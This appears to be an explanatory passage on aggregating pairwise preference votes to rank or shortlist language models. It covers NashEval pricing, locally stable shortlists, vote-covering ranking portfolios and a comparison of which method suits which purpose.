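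The NashEval paper tested its price term on 500 RouterBench prompts, pricing each request at 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. It compared NashEval with a single maximal lottery, an uncorrected version of NashEval, and a method that maximises predicted Bradley-Terry scores within a budget. NashEval had the lowest exploitability and the highest average win rate for its cost over most of the range from about \$2 to \$11 per 1,000 requests, but no clear advantage outside that range. As in the paper's main results, all runs used the same test prompts, so small leads may not carry over to new ones.

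### A shortlist for users who disagree

All the methods so far use pooled results, and pooled results can hide a large minority. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* instead asks which models should be on a list if each user will try all of them and keep a favourite. It uses a condition called local stability. A shortlist $W$ of $k$ models is locally stable if, for every model $a$ outside it,

$$P(\text{a user prefers } a \text{ to every model in } W) \leq \frac{1}{k}$$

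A list with $k$ places should include any model that more than $1/k$ of users prefer to every other model on it. For a list of five, at most 20% of users should prefer any given outside model to all five.

In an example from the paper, 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. Model a beats every other model 60–40, so it is the only winner. The Bradley-Terry ranking matches the majority's order, but its top three, a, b and c, are not a locally stable list, because 40% of users prefer f to all three and the limit for a list of three is 33%. Every locally stable list of three must include both a and f, even though f loses to every other model.

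The paper then gives a second population of ten equal groups, whose votes produce exactly the same majorities for every pair. In that population, the same top three (a, b and c) includes everyone's favourite. No method that uses only pooled pairwise results can distinguish the two populations. An evaluator with only those results could still choose a, b and f, a set that is locally stable in both populations.

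#### How the algorithm builds a shortlist

To learn whether a user prefers an outside model to a whole list, an evaluator needs several votes from the same person. The algorithm asks each user for a number of comparisons roughly proportional to $k$, and works in rounds:

1. Find a stable lottery over lists of about $k/2$ models, meaning a random list that satisfies the condition on average over the draws.
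2. From the lists in that lottery, pick the one that leaves the fewest users dissatisfied. A user is satisfied if their favourite on the list is at least as good as their favourite on about a quarter of the random lists.
3. Set the satisfied users aside and repeat for the rest, halving the size of the list each time.
4. Combine the lists from all the rounds.

The paper proves that the share of users who prefer any one outside model to the combined list is at most about $16/k$. We can follow the argument without its sampling errors. Suppose a share $s$ of users are satisfied in the first round but still prefer model $a$ to the chosen list. They also prefer $a$ to at least a quarter of the random lists, so on average at least $s/4$ of users prefer $a$ to a random list. Stability limits that average to $1/(k/2)$, or $2/k$, so $s$ is at most $8/k$. At most a quarter of users remain for the second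 round, where the list is half as long, so that round adds at most $4/k$. The total is

$$\frac{8}{k}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \dots\right) = \frac{16}{k}$$

This bound is 100% or more for a list of 16 models or fewer, so it gives no guarantee for the shortlists that most evaluators would publish.

The paper also turns shortlists into a ranking in which the top $k$ should be stable for every $k$. One version builds lists of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, then joins them in order. Its guarantee is four times weaker, so it excludes nothing at 64 models or fewer. Another version adds one model at a time and has no strong guarantee.

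#### Results in simulations

The algorithm chooses each comparison based on earlier votes, so it can't run on votes an arena has already collected. The paper therefore tests it on simulated users. One test used the top 20 Arena models and a simulated group of users for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each group's typical ranking was the Bradley-Terry order for its category, and individual users' rankings deviated from it at random.

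When users in a group agreed closely, the top four and top five of the overall Bradley-Terry ranking weren't locally stable. With moderate disagreement, only the top five failed, and with strong disagreement, every top $k$ was stable. Both new ranking methods were stable in all cases, which is far better than their guarantees, and the one with no strong guarantee did slightly better.

The failures at four and five models show that the problem could arise on a real leaderboard, but not that it does. The result depends on an assumption about how closely the users in a category agree, and nobody measured that agreement. The method also assumes that each user has one fixed ranking, but someone may prefer one model for code and another for letters.

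### Portfolios of rankings and models

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) studied about 89,000 existing Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. Since the data don't identify voters, they treat each vote as a separate user.

The portfolio is a small set of rankings that together cover most of the votes. A Bradley-Terry ranking covers a vote if it gives the winning model a win probability of at least $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the error that the evaluator accepts. The algorithm starts with an empty portfolio and repeatedly adds the ranking that covers the most uncovered votes, until the portfolio covers the target share of votes. The candidates include rankings fitted to particular languages, language families, tasks and periods.

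Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, while the single global ranking covered 21% at the same $\lambda$. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the votes come from groups with consistent but conflicting preferences. They consider language the most important difference because rankings for a language or language family fit that group's votes much better than the global ranking did.

Comparing 96% with 21% exaggerates how much the five rankings explain. A vote counts as covered if any of the five fits it, and the evaluator knows which one fits only after seeing the vote. Any ranking with widely spaced scores, paired with the same ranking in reverse order, would cover every vote even if voters chose by tossing a coin, because one of the two always gives the winner a high probability.

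The algorithm can't choose an exact reversal unless it is among the candidates, but rankings from small groups can have extreme scores by chance. Moondra and colleagues found that scores were less spread out for random groups of votes than for language groups, which is some evidence that languages really differ. A stronger test would fix in advance which ranking applies to each vote, for example by its language, and then measure how well the rankings predict new votes.

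They also build portfolios of models, and one with six models covers twice as many votes as the top six of the global ranking. This is closer to what a company needs when it decides which models to offer, since it shows that the top models in a ranking can complement each other poorly. But one vote per user isn't enough to check whether 40% of users would prefer some missing model to the whole list, as local stability requires.

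### Which method suits which purpose

The example with a 60/40 split among users shows how much the methods can differ on the same preferences.

| Method | Result | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Winner set | a | The best mixture, here a alone, wins at least half the pooled votes against any rival |
| Iterative maximal lotteries | a, b, c, d, e, f | Each level holds the winners among the systems still in the game |
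| Nash averaging | a at 0, all others at -0.20 | Each score is the system's average margin against the winning mixture |
| Locally stable shortlist of three | a, f and any one other | At most a third of users prefer the same outside model to the whole list |
| Portfolio of two rankings | a to f, and f to a | Nearly every vote fits at least one of the rankings |

The ranking by levels is the best of these methods for a public leaderboard whose readers want to know which systems beat which, as long as systems in the same level are shown as tied. Nash averaging is more useful to a developer who wants to know how far a model is behind the leading systems. The equilibrium ratings of Liu and colleagues suit a benchmark with many redundant prompts and a trusted automatic judge.

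A company that has to serve everyone with one system should compare the systems' worst defeats and prices, and a company that can split its traffic should solve the program with a budget. Neither should use the locally stable list to decide what to serve. If a service sent each request to a or f at random, every user would get their least favourite model half the time.

A shortlist works only if users can choose from it. For a menu of models in an app, local stability is the right goal, because the 40% can pick f while the majority picks a. The evaluator then needs several votes from each user, and an anonymous arena with one vote per visit doesn't provide them. Until such data exist, a portfolio of models by language or task is a reasonable substitute, if the evaluator checks it on votes that weren't used to choose it.
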